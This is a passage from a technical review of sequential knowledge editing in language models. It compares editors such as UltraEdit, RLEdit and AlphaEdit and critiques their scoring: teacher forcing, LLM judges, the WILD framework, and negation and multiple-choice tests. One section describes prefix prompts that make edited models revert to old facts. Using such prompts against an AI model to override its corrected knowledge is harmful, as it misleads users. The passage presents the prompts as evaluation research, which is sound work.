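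Their retrieval system stores each edit as a question and answer. When a new question arrives, it finds the two stored questions closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt, with their answers. Averaged over five models and all eight time steps, the system was nearly three times as accurate on the edited questions as the editing methods, and also did better on rewordings of them.

| Test | Result with retrieval |
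|---|---|
| Edited question | nearly perfect |
| Plain rewording | 78.6% |
| Persona rewording | 66.2% |
| Two-hop question | close to the pre-edit level |

The near-perfect result is unsurprising, because the system had stored the exact test questions. A system that searched ordinary documents would probably do worse. The rewordings are a better test, and on those, accuracy on older batches fell as the memory filled up with other facts. This is a kind of forgetting, even though retrieval never changed the model. On two-hop questions, the system found both facts it needed only 10% of the time, and even then the models had trouble combining them. Answering took at most twice as long as without retrieval.

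The other alternative was LoRA, which trains a small set of weights called an adapter. Thede and colleagues trained it for ten passes over each time step. It worked well for roughly the first 100,000 edits, then declined to the pre-edit level or below. They also tried merging, which blends the adapter's weights after each time step, with an interpolation weight of 0.25. Merged LoRA began more slowly but overtook plain LoRA at about 100,000 edits, so a test of 50,000 edits would have ranked plain LoRA higher. Merged LoRA also forgot very little, and training on new facts sometimes improved its answers about old ones.

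This is good evidence that an editing paper should include both baselines, but the comparison with LoRA isn't quite even. LoRA went through only eight updates, each with tens of thousands of pairs or more, while ROME had collapsed after a few hundred updates. For monthly updates, merged LoRA is clearly the method to beat. The experiment doesn't show how well it would handle corrections that arrive one by one, and ten passes over a single fact would be very different training. Adapter size also mattered, as larger adapters were unstable and failed completely on Mistral.

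### UltraEdit's longer runs

UltraEdit came out two months after Thede and colleagues' study, which concluded that current editing methods seemed unsuitable for large-scale sequential use. Its developers first reported runs of 100,000 to 1 million edits. In the 2026 journal version, Gu and colleagues raised the maximum to 2 million. These are their reliability scores for Mistral-7B:

| Dataset | Before editing | Shorter run | Longer run |
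|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 44.5% | 85.3% after 20,000 edits | 81.1% after 100,000 |
| WikiBigEdit | 39.1% | 76.0% after 17,000 | 71.8% after 500,000 |
| UltraEditBench | 30.8% | 83.7% after 20,000 | 81.7% after 2 million |

The declines are small for such an increase in length, though some other models had larger ones. On WikiBigEdit, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct fell from 79.6% to 69.0%. Gu and colleagues stopped testing the earlier methods at 17,000 or 20,000 edits, so the paper has no comparable results for them. At those lengths UltraEdit usually led, though RLEdit was slightly ahead on ZsRE with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, by 91.3% to 90.1%. The longer runs show that UltraEdit can handle 2 million edits under this scoring, but not whether RLEdit can too.

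Gu and colleagues explain that most rivals are several hundred times slower and that some need extra training data. Ma and colleagues' speed measurements on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct support this for AlphaEdit, which took 6.02 seconds per edit and would need about 139 days for 2 million edits. UltraEdit took 0.07 seconds per edit, or 39 hours for 2 million. But RLEdit took only 0.22 seconds per edit, so it could have made 500,000 edits in about 31 hours, plus the time to train the editor. UltraEditBench has enough records for both the training and the test.

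The difference in scale looks smaller when counted in updates rather than edits. At 100 edits per batch, UltraEdit made its 2 million edits in 20,000 updates, two and a half times the 8,000 in the HiEdit test. WISE edits one fact at a time, so in Gu and colleagues' comparison it needed the same number of updates to make only 20,000 edits.

The rivals' scores also vary between papers. On FEVER, a dataset of claims that the model has to judge true or false, Gu and colleagues report 14% reliability for RLEdit with GPT-J, while Ma and colleagues report 97% with the same method, model, number of edits (20,000) and batch size (100). For AlphaEdit on ZsRE with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, they report 74% and 86% respectively. Differences in settings or editor training may explain the gaps. Whatever the cause, a ranking that depends on a single run of a rival method deserves caution.

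### Data, method or scoring

Thede and colleagues saw editing fail within 10,000 edits, while Gu and colleagues saw it succeed at 500,000. The choice of dataset explains little of this difference, because both teams used WikiBigEdit and got similar results for the older methods. In Gu and colleagues' tests on WikiBigEdit, MEMIT scored between 0% and 1.6% after 17,000 edits. WISE scored 37% with Mistral-7B, below the unedited model's 39%, but it beat the unedited models with GPT-J and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

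Most of the difference in survival comes from the editing method. Thede and colleagues' pessimism was justified for the editors they tested, but it doesn't extend to the newer ones they did not test, UltraEdit, RLEdit and AlphaEdit. Under identical conditions, UltraEdit holds up where MEMIT collapses.

The scoring method has more influence on how high the numbers are. Gu and colleagues repeated their ZsRE test with an LLM judge, a second language model that reads each answer and marks it right or wrong.

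| Model | UltraEdit, usual scoring | UltraEdit, LLM judge | RLEdit, LLM judge | AlphaEdit, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 85.3% | 24.5% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.0% | 32.7% | 17.1% | 0.1% |

UltraEdit's reliability dropped by 37 to 61 points. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, it also fell behind AlphaEdit, although it did much better on unrelated questions (40% against 25%). Gu and colleagues didn't use the judge on other datasets or after 2 million edits because of its cost. The longest runs therefore show that UltraEdit's usual score holds steady, but not how many of the 2 million facts the model would state correctly in a normal answer.

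Absolute scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Thede and colleagues class 82% of WikiBigEdit's questions as unsolved across their five models, while Gu and colleagues' unedited models scored 25% to 39% on the same benchmark. The two sets of models differ, and the selection of questions or the scoring may differ too. Gu and colleagues also didn't include retrieval or LoRA among their baselines. UltraEdit clearly remains effective over more edits than the older editors, but it is unknown whether it beats merged LoRA on the same facts.

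### Why some recent editors last longer

Ma and colleagues call the rescaling that UltraEdit and RLEdit share lifelong normalization. For each edit, the editor joins two lists of numbers into one vector z: the hidden state h, which is the input to the layer that it will change, and the gradient v, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should move. It then rescales each entry:

z̃ = (z − m) / σ

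Here m is the running mean and σ the running standard deviation over all the edits so far. Each new batch updates both. If the batch contains n edits, its mean is z̄ and the total is now N edits, then

new m = old m + (n/N) × (z̄ − old m)

The editor only needs to keep these running totals, not the earlier edits themselves. UltraEdit then chooses the weight change Δ that minimises

‖HΔ − V‖² + ‖Δ‖²

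where H contains the hidden states for the batch and V the rescaled gradients, multiplied by a step size and a factor that depends on the hidden state. The first term makes the change carry out the edits, and the second keeps it small.

Subtracting the mean matters because a gradient has a part common to most edits and a part specific to the fact being edited. The common part pushes the weights in the same direction every time, so 20,000 updates move them 20,000 steps that way. The specific parts mostly point in unrelated directions and partly cancel out. If they were fully independent, their total would grow with the square root of the number of updates, to about 141 steps. Removing the common part therefore slows the drift that leads to collapse and makes a new update less likely to undo an old one.

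The measurements fit this account. Consecutive updates to GPT-J were almost at right angles only with normalization. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the normalized updates stayed bounded in size, while those from AlphaEdit, which has no normalization component, kept growing.

Ma and colleagues also ran the second half of a sequence alone and compared it with the same edits in the full sequence. These edits worked better when the earlier ones had come first. Earlier edits improve the editor's estimate of the mean and spread, which can outweigh the interference they cause. Ma and colleagues built StableEdit on this finding. It begins with a warm-up of 2,000 edits, or 20,000 for the longest runs. It also accounts for correlations between gradient entries, whereas UltraEdit rescales each entry separately. On WikiBigEdit with GPT-J, StableEdit reached 71.5% reliability after 500,000 edits, compared with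 66.5% for UltraEdit.

For the same reason, UltraEdit's results for batches of 100 may not carry over to single edits. In its published formulas, the first batch sets the initial mean. If that batch contains only one edit, the mean equals the edit's own values, so the rescaled vector is zero and the weights don't change. A warm-up would solve this, but without it, a tester running UltraEdit one edit at a time would start from very poor estimates.

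Without normalization, the edits failed to take effect but the models remained intact, although both papers describe the result as a drastic drop or collapse. In Ma and colleagues' test of StableEdit on Mistral-7B, reliability on WikiBigEdit fell from 78.90% to 39.13%, but the unedited model scored 39.14%. In Gu and colleagues' ZsRE test, average reliability for UltraEdit fell to 36.15%, exactly the average for their three unedited models. The edits may have failed because a step size chosen for rescaled gradients is far too small for raw ones. If so, a larger step might restore part of the effect. Gu and colleagues did produce a real collapse when they kept the normalization but stopped updating its running statistics, which reduced reliability to 1.1% and the score on unrelated questions to 0.1%.

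Normalization isn't sufficient either. MEND also uses it, and scored 0% on ZsRE with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. MALMEN, a successor to MEND designed for large batches, combines normalization with the same kind of penalised equation as UltraEdit. It reached 95% on FEVER with that model but only 4% on ZsRE. RLEdit also has both components but scored 91%, so its training on whole sequences of edits probably contributes a good deal.

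Ma and colleagues' mathematical guarantees assume that all edits come from one fixed distribution and that the typical gradient changes less and less as editing goes on. A benchmark built from a single dataset nearly meets the first condition, but a real stream of corrections might contain sports results for a month and then drug warnings. Ma and colleagues partly tested such a shift by warming StableEdit up on medical edits before running ZsRE and FEVER, which changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average. The main sequence still came from one dataset each time, so a change of subject halfway through a long run remains untested.

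## Scoring whether an edit took and carries over to new wordings

Once all the edits are in, the tester scores the model's answers to the edit prompts and their rewordings. Let xᵢ be the prompt of edit i, xᵢ′ its rewording, yᵢ the target and f the edited system. Over N edits,

Reliability = (1/N) Σ m(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Generality = (1/N) Σ m(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′))

The function m scores a single answer. Papers that report these two averages often define m differently, so their percentages can mean quite different things.

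### One name, three tests

Whole-answer match, the strictest version, gives 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, so "Coppola" scores 0 when the target is "Horacio Coppola".

The token match ratio gives partial credit. If the target has L tokens,

m = (number of positions where the output token equals the target token) / L

*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) uses this version to test a codebook editor modelled on GRACE. The model generates its own answer but is stopped after L tokens.

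For CounterFact, the tester computes how probable the new and old answers are after the prompt x, without needing a written answer from the model. m is 1 if P(new | x) > P(old | x).

The same edit can pass or fail depending on how it is scored. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The unedited model answered "Aubert", and the target is "John Russell Hind". Suppose each word of the target is one token, and the edited model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 in turn. Suppose also that its most likely third word is "Smith", at 0.3, and that the probability of "Aubert" has dropped to 0.001. The model then writes "John Russell Smith".

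| Test | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer match | "John Russell Smith" is not "John Russell Hind" | 0 |
| Token match ratio | 2 of 3 tokens | 0.67 |
| CounterFact's comparison | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is more than 0.001 | 1 |

The token match ratio can also be 0 for a correct answer that an LLM judge would accept. If the target is "John Russell Hind" and the model writes "It was John Russell Hind", its first three tokens are "It was John", and none of them matches the target token in the same position.

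A score near 50% on this comparison can also mean complete failure, because a model that editing has reduced to noise would still rank the new answer above the old one about half the time. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparison as the typical definition of success in earlier work and requires an exact token match instead. This made little difference to AlphaEdit's score on CounterFact, which was 95.6% after 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, compared with the 98.9% its developers had reported for the same number of edits.

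Comparing the probabilities of the new and old answers can also be the harder test. Gu and Huang's team measured the average gap between the two answers' log-probabilities (new minus old). After UltraEdit had edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gap was −7.28, so the new answer was typically about 1,450 times less probable than the old one. Yet UltraEdit's reliability on the same edits was 74% under teacher forcing, which Yang and colleagues found raises results considerably.

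A paper's printed definition doesn't always show which test the researchers ran, so the evaluation code is a safer guide. In the UltraEdit paper, Gu and colleagues define reliability as the share of edits for which the target is the model's most probable answer. That reads like whole-answer match, but the later study lists UltraEdit among the papers that used teacher forcing.

The later study also scored one set of 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in several ways. These are the results when the model wrote its own answers:

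| | Reliability, whole-answer match | Generality, whole-answer match | Reliability, LLM judge | Generality, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 18.1% | 16.3% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 67.8% | 84.4% | 77.8% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.4% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 49.2% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

The judge gave the unedited model and AlphaEdit higher scores than exact matching did, but gave RLEdit lower ones. It is instructed to reject any answer that contradicts the target or repeats itself, so RLEdit's outputs probably often started correctly and then went wrong. RLEdit's reliability lead over UltraEdit was 14 points under one test and 2 under the other.

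### The score before editing

According to the appendix of the UltraEdit paper, unedited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct already scores 36.76% on ZsRE reliability, so UltraEdit's 90.07% after 20,000 edits is a gain of about 53 points, or 84% of the gain that was possible. The starting score changes how the other editors look too:

| Method | Reliability after 20,000 ZsRE edits | Change from 36.8% |
|---|---|---|
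| Fine-tuning | 12.2% | −24.5 |
| WISE | 40.9% | +4.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.3% | +37.6 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | +53.3 |
| RLEdit | 91.3% | +54.6 |

WISE barely improved on the unedited model, though without the right-hand column it would seem to have succeeded on two edits in five. Fine-tuning made the model worse at the questions it was trained on.

The pre-edit score has to be measured with the same scoring method as the final score, because it also depends on the method. In the 1,000-edit experiment, the unedited model scored 18% by whole-answer match, 34% with the judge and 46% with teacher forcing. Much of the 46% must be credit for fragments of answers.

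A very low pre-edit score can mislead in the other direction by making editing look more effective than it was. The same LLaMA model scores 0.02% on FEVER's claims before editing and 95.4% after UltraEdit. Guessing among FEVER's three labels would score far higher than 0.02%, so the unedited model was probably answering in a form that the scoring didn't accept. If so, part of the 95-point gain may come from learning which form to use.

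Testers can avoid some of this by editing only what the model gets wrong. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2025) criticises existing datasets for not ensuring that the model answers incorrectly before the edit. Selecting only incorrect answers makes the final score easier to interpret, but it also makes the set of edits specific to one model.

### Rewordings, personas and two-hop questions

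Reworded prompts expose editors that, like GRACE, tie the new answer to one exact sentence. For editors that change the weights, simple rewordings are usually an easy test. One ZsRE record rewords "Which fictional universe does Super-man belong to?" as "In which fictional universe does Super-man exist?", and UltraEdit scored less than three points lower on reworded prompts than on the original ones with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

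WikiBigEdit's persona and two-hop questions are harder. Gu and colleagues report these results for UltraEdit after 17,000 edits:

| Question | Mistral-7B before | After | Gain | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 39.1% | 76.0% | 36.9 | 24.9% | 79.6% | 54.7 |
| Plain rewording | 38.2% | 70.2% | 31.9 | 35.5% | 73.5% | 38.0 |
| Persona | 35.5% | 62.3% | 26.7 | 32.7% | 66.6% | 33.9 |
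| Two-hop | 29.9% | 35.8% | 5.9 | 26.4% | 35.6% | 9.2 |

LLaMA's starting score of 24.9% on the edit prompt is probably a mistake. The other three models in the appendix score about a point higher on the edit prompt than on its rewording, but LLaMA appears to score ten points lower. Its true starting score is likely around 36%, which would make the gain about 43 points.

Accuracy drops another seven or eight points from plain rewordings to persona questions, but most of the edit still carries over. Very little carries over to the two-hop questions. Each two-hop answer depends on two edited facts, so a fair ceiling is below 100%. If 79.6% of edits hold and failures are independent, both edits hold for about 63% of the questions. LLaMA scores 35.6%, well below that ceiling, compared with 26.4% for an unedited model.

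Other editors did worse on the two-hop questions. RLEdit gained less than two points with LLaMA. AlphaEdit had 63% reliability but scored 0.01%, far below the unedited model. Trouble combining facts can't explain a drop that large, so AlphaEdit must have damaged the model's handling of these questions in some other way. A results table with only reliability and generality (63% and 55%) would not have shown this drop.

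The same gap is more serious in medicine, where a correct answer often depends on a chain of reasoning. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) found that editing simple answers into a model often produced superficial updates that generalised poorly. It proposes having the model write a rationale and using that as the editing target instead of the answer alone.

### Averages

Many papers combine reliability, generality and locality into one number. For instance, *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló et al., 2026) leads with an improvement of up to 14% in average accuracy.

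Fang and colleagues use the geometric mean for HoReN:

Overall = (reliability × generality × locality)^(1/3)

This punishes a single bad score much more than the ordinary mean does. Their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B after 1,000 ZsRE edits show the difference:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
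| WISE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The geometric mean separates the two editors clearly, and is the better choice for a ranking.

Both averages still need to be compared with a pre-edit score. An unedited model has a locality of 1.00 when locality means unchanged answers. With the whole-answer scores of 0.18 and 0.16 from the 1,000-edit experiment, it would get an ordinary mean of 0.45 and a geometric mean of 0.31. GRACE's geometric mean of 0.37 is not much higher, even though it gives the right answer to almost every edit prompt.

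### Choosing between the old answer and the new

Several recent studies examine whether an edit that passes these tests has changed the knowledge stored in the model, or only its output after a familiar prompt. Gu and Huang's team gave the edited model a multiple-choice question listing the old and new answers, sometimes with an "uncertain" option, and told it to choose from its own memory. They call it "surface compliance" when the model writes the new answer to an open-ended question but doesn't select it from the list.

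They tried to use only facts on which the model's answer was stable. The unedited model answered each ZsRE question and wrote passages supporting its answer. It then answered again after reading the passages, and they discarded the question if the answer changed.

| | Writes the new answer (whole-answer match) | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
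| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit did equally well on both tests. RLEdit and UltraEdit lost most of their advantage over the unedited model when the old answer was shown. Three of UltraEdit's developers co-wrote the paper, so UltraEdit's loss isn't due to rivals running it badly.

RLEdit's average log-probability gap was 8.17, so after the edit prompt the new answer was typically about 3,500 times more probable than the old one. A typical edit would easily pass CounterFact's comparison, yet the edited model gave the new answer less than half the time.

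The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit fall below the unedited model, but in their table of choices, both are slightly above it. When they varied the wording and the order of the options, the unedited model's average rate ranged from 38% to 51%, depending mostly on whether "uncertain" was an option. UltraEdit's 37.3% is therefore hard to distinguish from no edit, and RLEdit's 41.9% is only a little easier to distinguish.

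The facts were supposed to be selected so that the old and new answers differed in every record, but the judge marked 34% of the unedited model's answers correct. Some pairs may have been two wordings of the same answer, in which case choosing the "old" option wouldn't be an error. Alternatively, the model may have answered differently under the test prompt.

The team then edited the same 1,000 facts twice more, first replacing each answer with a false one and then restoring the original target. After the third round, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the target 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the first. The rate fell from 41.9% to 27.8% with RLEdit and from 37.3% to 34.2% with UltraEdit. The team attributes the drops to traces of the conflicting edits. But each model had also been through 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and AlphaEdit deteriorates over long runs even when no fact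 repeats. Comparing these results with a run of 3,000 different facts would separate the two causes.

### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

Liu and colleagues tested whether edited models pay attention to the words between the subject and the answer. One CounterFact edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They gave the edited model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and counted a failure whenever it continued with "English". They ran nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, for 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The ranges below cover all nine on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct:

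| Dataset | New answer after the normal prompt | New answer after the negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% |

They also reversed the experiment by editing in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English. On CounterFact, the models then answered "English" to the normal prompt 76% to 86% of the time.

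Such failures are likely because these methods, like ROME, attach the new answer to the end of the subject's name. A language model reads from left to right, so its state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next, and the edit takes effect either way. Later layers would have to correct for the "not". UltraEdit uses the model's internal state at the position of the answer, after the model has read the whole prompt, so we can't infer from these results how it would do.

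Liu and colleagues' Wiki-Counterfact figures contradict their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, MEMIT gave the new answer 77.5% of the time after the normal prompt and 6.2% after the negated one. So editing doesn't make this failure inevitable, and the wording of the dataset may have a lot to do with it.

The negation test also needs a comparison with the unedited model, which the main results tables leave out. People who write that someone's mother tongue "is not" a certain language usually name the one readers would expect. If the unedited model completes the negated prompt with "French", it has a general difficulty with negation that editing didn't cause.

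Their other test turned each edit into a statement and had the model judge whether it was true. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT scored 93% on CounterFact's ordinary prompts, but the model judged only 37% of the edited statements true. All nine methods scored between 27% and 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models weren't guessing but mostly rejecting statements that they would themselves complete. This is harder to explain away than the negation result. On ZsRE, the figures were close to 50%. A stricter version would add an equal number of false statements, since a model that always answered "true" would score 100% on the edited ones.

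### Prompts that bring back the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put text about the old answer in front of the edit prompt. They started with facts that the unedited model knew and wrote three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated many times, or a question containing it. After an edit that moved Tim Cook from Apple to the BBC, for example, the model read "Apple" ten times and then "Tim Cook is employed by". The table gives the share of prompts on which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer, using facts from CounterFact:

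| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

All four had reliability of 98% or more on the same facts, measured with CounterFact's comparison. (The formula in the appendix has the old and new answers the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would reward an editor for changing nothing.)

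Xie and colleagues traced the reversal to two places in the model. In earlier layers, the prefix weakened the build-up of the new answer at the end of the subject's name. In later layers, certain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carried the old answer to the position where the model predicts its next word.

Xie and colleagues kept a prompt only if it had already drawn the old answer from a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary edit fails. AlphaEdit's 73% means that most prompts that brought back the old answer with one of those editors also did so with AlphaEdit.

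Text in the prompt also normally influences a model's answers. In the multiple-choice study, the unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time after reading a passage that supported it, up from 33.7%. Evidently, a few sentences can override facts learned in ordinary training too. To show that edits are weaker, a tester would have to use the same kind of prefix against facts learned in training and compare the rates.

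### What defenders of the standard tests can answer

Reliability arguably measures what most users want, which is the new answer to a plain question. Someone who runs a question-answering service may never need the model to complete a negated sentence. The stricter tests don't observe the model's memory directly either. They also score outputs, such as a multiple-choice answer, and when two kinds of output disagree, the format may be the cause.

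That defence works best against the prefix and negation results, where the unedited model might show the same weakness. It doesn't explain why AlphaEdit and RLEdit, whose whole-answer scores were only 5.5 points apart, differed by 37.5 points when the same model had to choose between the same answers. A general weakness at multiple choice would have affected both. The multiple-choice test therefore revealed a real difference between the editors that the standard scores didn't show. Gu and colleagues put its running time at 0.88 minutes, compared with about 11 hours for the LLM judge when it marks one answer at a time.

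## How teacher-forced scoring raises the results

Many editing papers compute reliability scores using teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training, when they should score answers that the model has written. The tester appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the combined text and checks which token the model ranked highest at each position of the answer. The model therefore already has the correct first token of the answer in its input when it predicts the second.

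An invented example shows the effect. The question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Suppose that each word of the target is one token, and that the edited model would answer "Albert Einstein" if simply asked the question.

| Position | What the model has read after the question | Its most likely next token | Correct token | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
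| 1 | nothing | Albert | Wilhelm | 0 |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad | Conrad | 1 |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Röntgen | 1 |

The model scores 67% because teacher forcing supplies "Wilhelm", and the model only has to continue a famous name. When it writes its own answer, it starts with "Albert" and scores 0. Teacher forcing can inflate the score further when the answer has more tokens. If "Röntgen" were three tokens and the model predicted them all, the score would rise to 80%, though its own answer would still be wrong.

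Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem using the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The target answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". A model that would answer "Beyoncé is the writer" can still match three of the five target words under teacher forcing.

In symbols, let x be the question, y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the target and ŷ₁, ŷ₂, … the model's predictions. The two ways of choosing token j are

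teacher forcing: ŷⱼ = the most likely token given x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁

autoregressive decoding: ŷⱼ = the most likely token given x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁

Teacher forcing supplies the length of the target answer as well as its content. The evaluation scores only as many positions as the target has tokens, so it doesn't test whether the model stops at the right point. A model that would follow "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" with forty words of nonsense could still get a perfect score.

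### How much the fed tokens can add

Feeding the model the target's tokens raises its score only when the tester gives partial credit. Suppose the model predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing. If it then generates its own answer, always taking the most likely token, its first token is correct. It therefore predicts the second token from the same text as before and gets that right too, and so on to the end. A tester who counts only fully correct answers, and cuts generated answers at the target's length, gets the same result with or without teacher forcing.

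The inflation from teacher-forced scoring is limited. If the teacher-forced token match ratio is r and every target has L tokens, the share of completely correct answers lies between 1 − L(1 − r) and r. A score of 90% on three-token targets therefore means that between 70% and 90% of the answers are completely correct, and a score of 100% means that all of them are. If accuracy in ordinary use is far below this range, something else is responsible, such as a different prompt or a failure to stop generating after the answer.

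By the same reasoning, testers with older code can easily fix part of the problem by counting an edit as successful only if every position is correct. This removes the partial credit but keeps the length cut-off.

### Where the practice came from

Yang and colleagues traced teacher forcing to the evaluation code published with early editing methods, including ROME's code for ZsRE. Later papers reused that code or followed its approach, as did EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit that many researchers use to run and compare editors. EasyEdit now also supports the scoring that Yang and colleagues propose, so a paper that reports using EasyEdit could have used either kind.

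### QAEdit and WILD

To measure the inflation, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit from questions already used to test language models. Its 19,249 records combine three datasets: 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches; 11,313 from the trivia dataset TriviaQA; and 4,326 from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote a paraphrase. The questions lean heavily towards art, culture, history and politics.

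Dropping the questions that each model already answered correctly left 12,715 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7b and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b. The study also used 10,000 records each from ZsRE and CounterFact, without that filter. The six editors were FT-M, MEND, a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE, though MEND doesn't work with Llama-3-8b.

They scored the edited models in the usual way and again with a framework they call WILD, for "Without Intervention, Live Decoding". WILD changes four settings:

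| Setting | Usual scoring | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the bare question, exactly as in the edit | the question with a short instruction to answer it |
| Decoding | teacher forcing | autoregressive decoding |
| Cut-off | the length of the target | natural stopping, for example at a full stop, a line break or the end-of-text marker |
| Marking | token match ratio | an LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) |

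In the main experiment, each edit started from a fresh copy of the original model, so no earlier edits could interfere. On QAEdit with Llama-2-7b-chat, average reliability fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. Across all three models, it fell from 95.6% to 38.9%.

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat, usual → WILD | Mistral-7b, usual → WILD | Llama-3-8b, usual → WILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% → 61.1% | 100.0% → 56.2% | 100.0% → 56.0% |
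| MEND | 94.2% → 33.3% | 90.3% → 54.4% | not run |
| ROME | 95.5% → 58.5% | 84.5% → 55.5% | 98.7% → 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% → 55.2% | 85.0% → 56.3% | 96.7% → 64.9% |
| GRACE | 98.3% → 1.2% | 99.1% → 1.8% | 99.9% → 1.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% → 21.6% | 97.9% → 2.4% | 91.0% → 12.1% |

The change in ranking matters more than the fall in the average score. On Mistral-7b, GRACE and WISE ranked second and third under the usual scoring but last under WILD. A fixed correction can't turn a published teacher-forced score into a realistic one, because methods that all score above 90% with teacher forcing can score anywhere from 1% to 69% under WILD.

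QAEdit's difficulty explains little of the fall in reliability. Average reliability under WILD was 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact, only 5 to 17 points higher than on QAEdit. Changing the scoring lowered reliability by 41 to 57 points on each dataset.

WILD doesn't always give a lower score than teacher-forced scoring. On CounterFact's reworded prompts, five of the 17 combinations of method and model scored higher under WILD. ROME's generality on Llama-3-8b, for instance, rose from 42.2% to 49.1%. CounterFact targets are often a single word, such as "tennis", so teacher forcing supplies few correct tokens. The judge also accepts a correct answer that starts a few words into the output.

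### Separating the four causes

Yang and colleagues then changed the settings separately, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 randomly chosen QAEdit records. Their results fit together as a sequence in which each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it:

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring, bare question | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
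| Autoregressive decoding | 100.0% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
| LLM judge | 100.0% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Natural stopping | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| Instruction added to the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

With the bare question as the prompt, scores changed little when the model was no longer fed the correct answer tokens, except for WISE. FT-M's score couldn't fall because it had already predicted every token correctly. The large drops, of 43 to 80 points, came when the model had to end its own answer.

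Yang and colleagues looked at what the models wrote after the point where the usual scoring would have cut them off. They give an example of each of three problems:

| Problem | Target | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | the full name, over and over |
| Irrelevant information | Mary Kom | that Mary Kom was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics, when the question was about India's upper house of parliament |
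| Incorrect information | April 1st | that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd |

All three outputs begin with the target, so cutting them to the target's length makes them look perfect. These failures likely occur because the editing objective makes the target tokens more probable but usually doesn't train the model to stop after them.

The instruction raised FT-M from 20.2% to 52.8%, probably because a question-and-answer format helps the model stop where an answer should end. But GRACE dropped to zero because a few extra words kept its codebook from matching the question.

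The order of the changes affects how much of the fall each one seems to cause. These are the results with the instruction present from the start:

| Scoring, with the instruction | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, target length, token match ratio | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Autoregressive decoding | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
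| LLM judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Natural stopping | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

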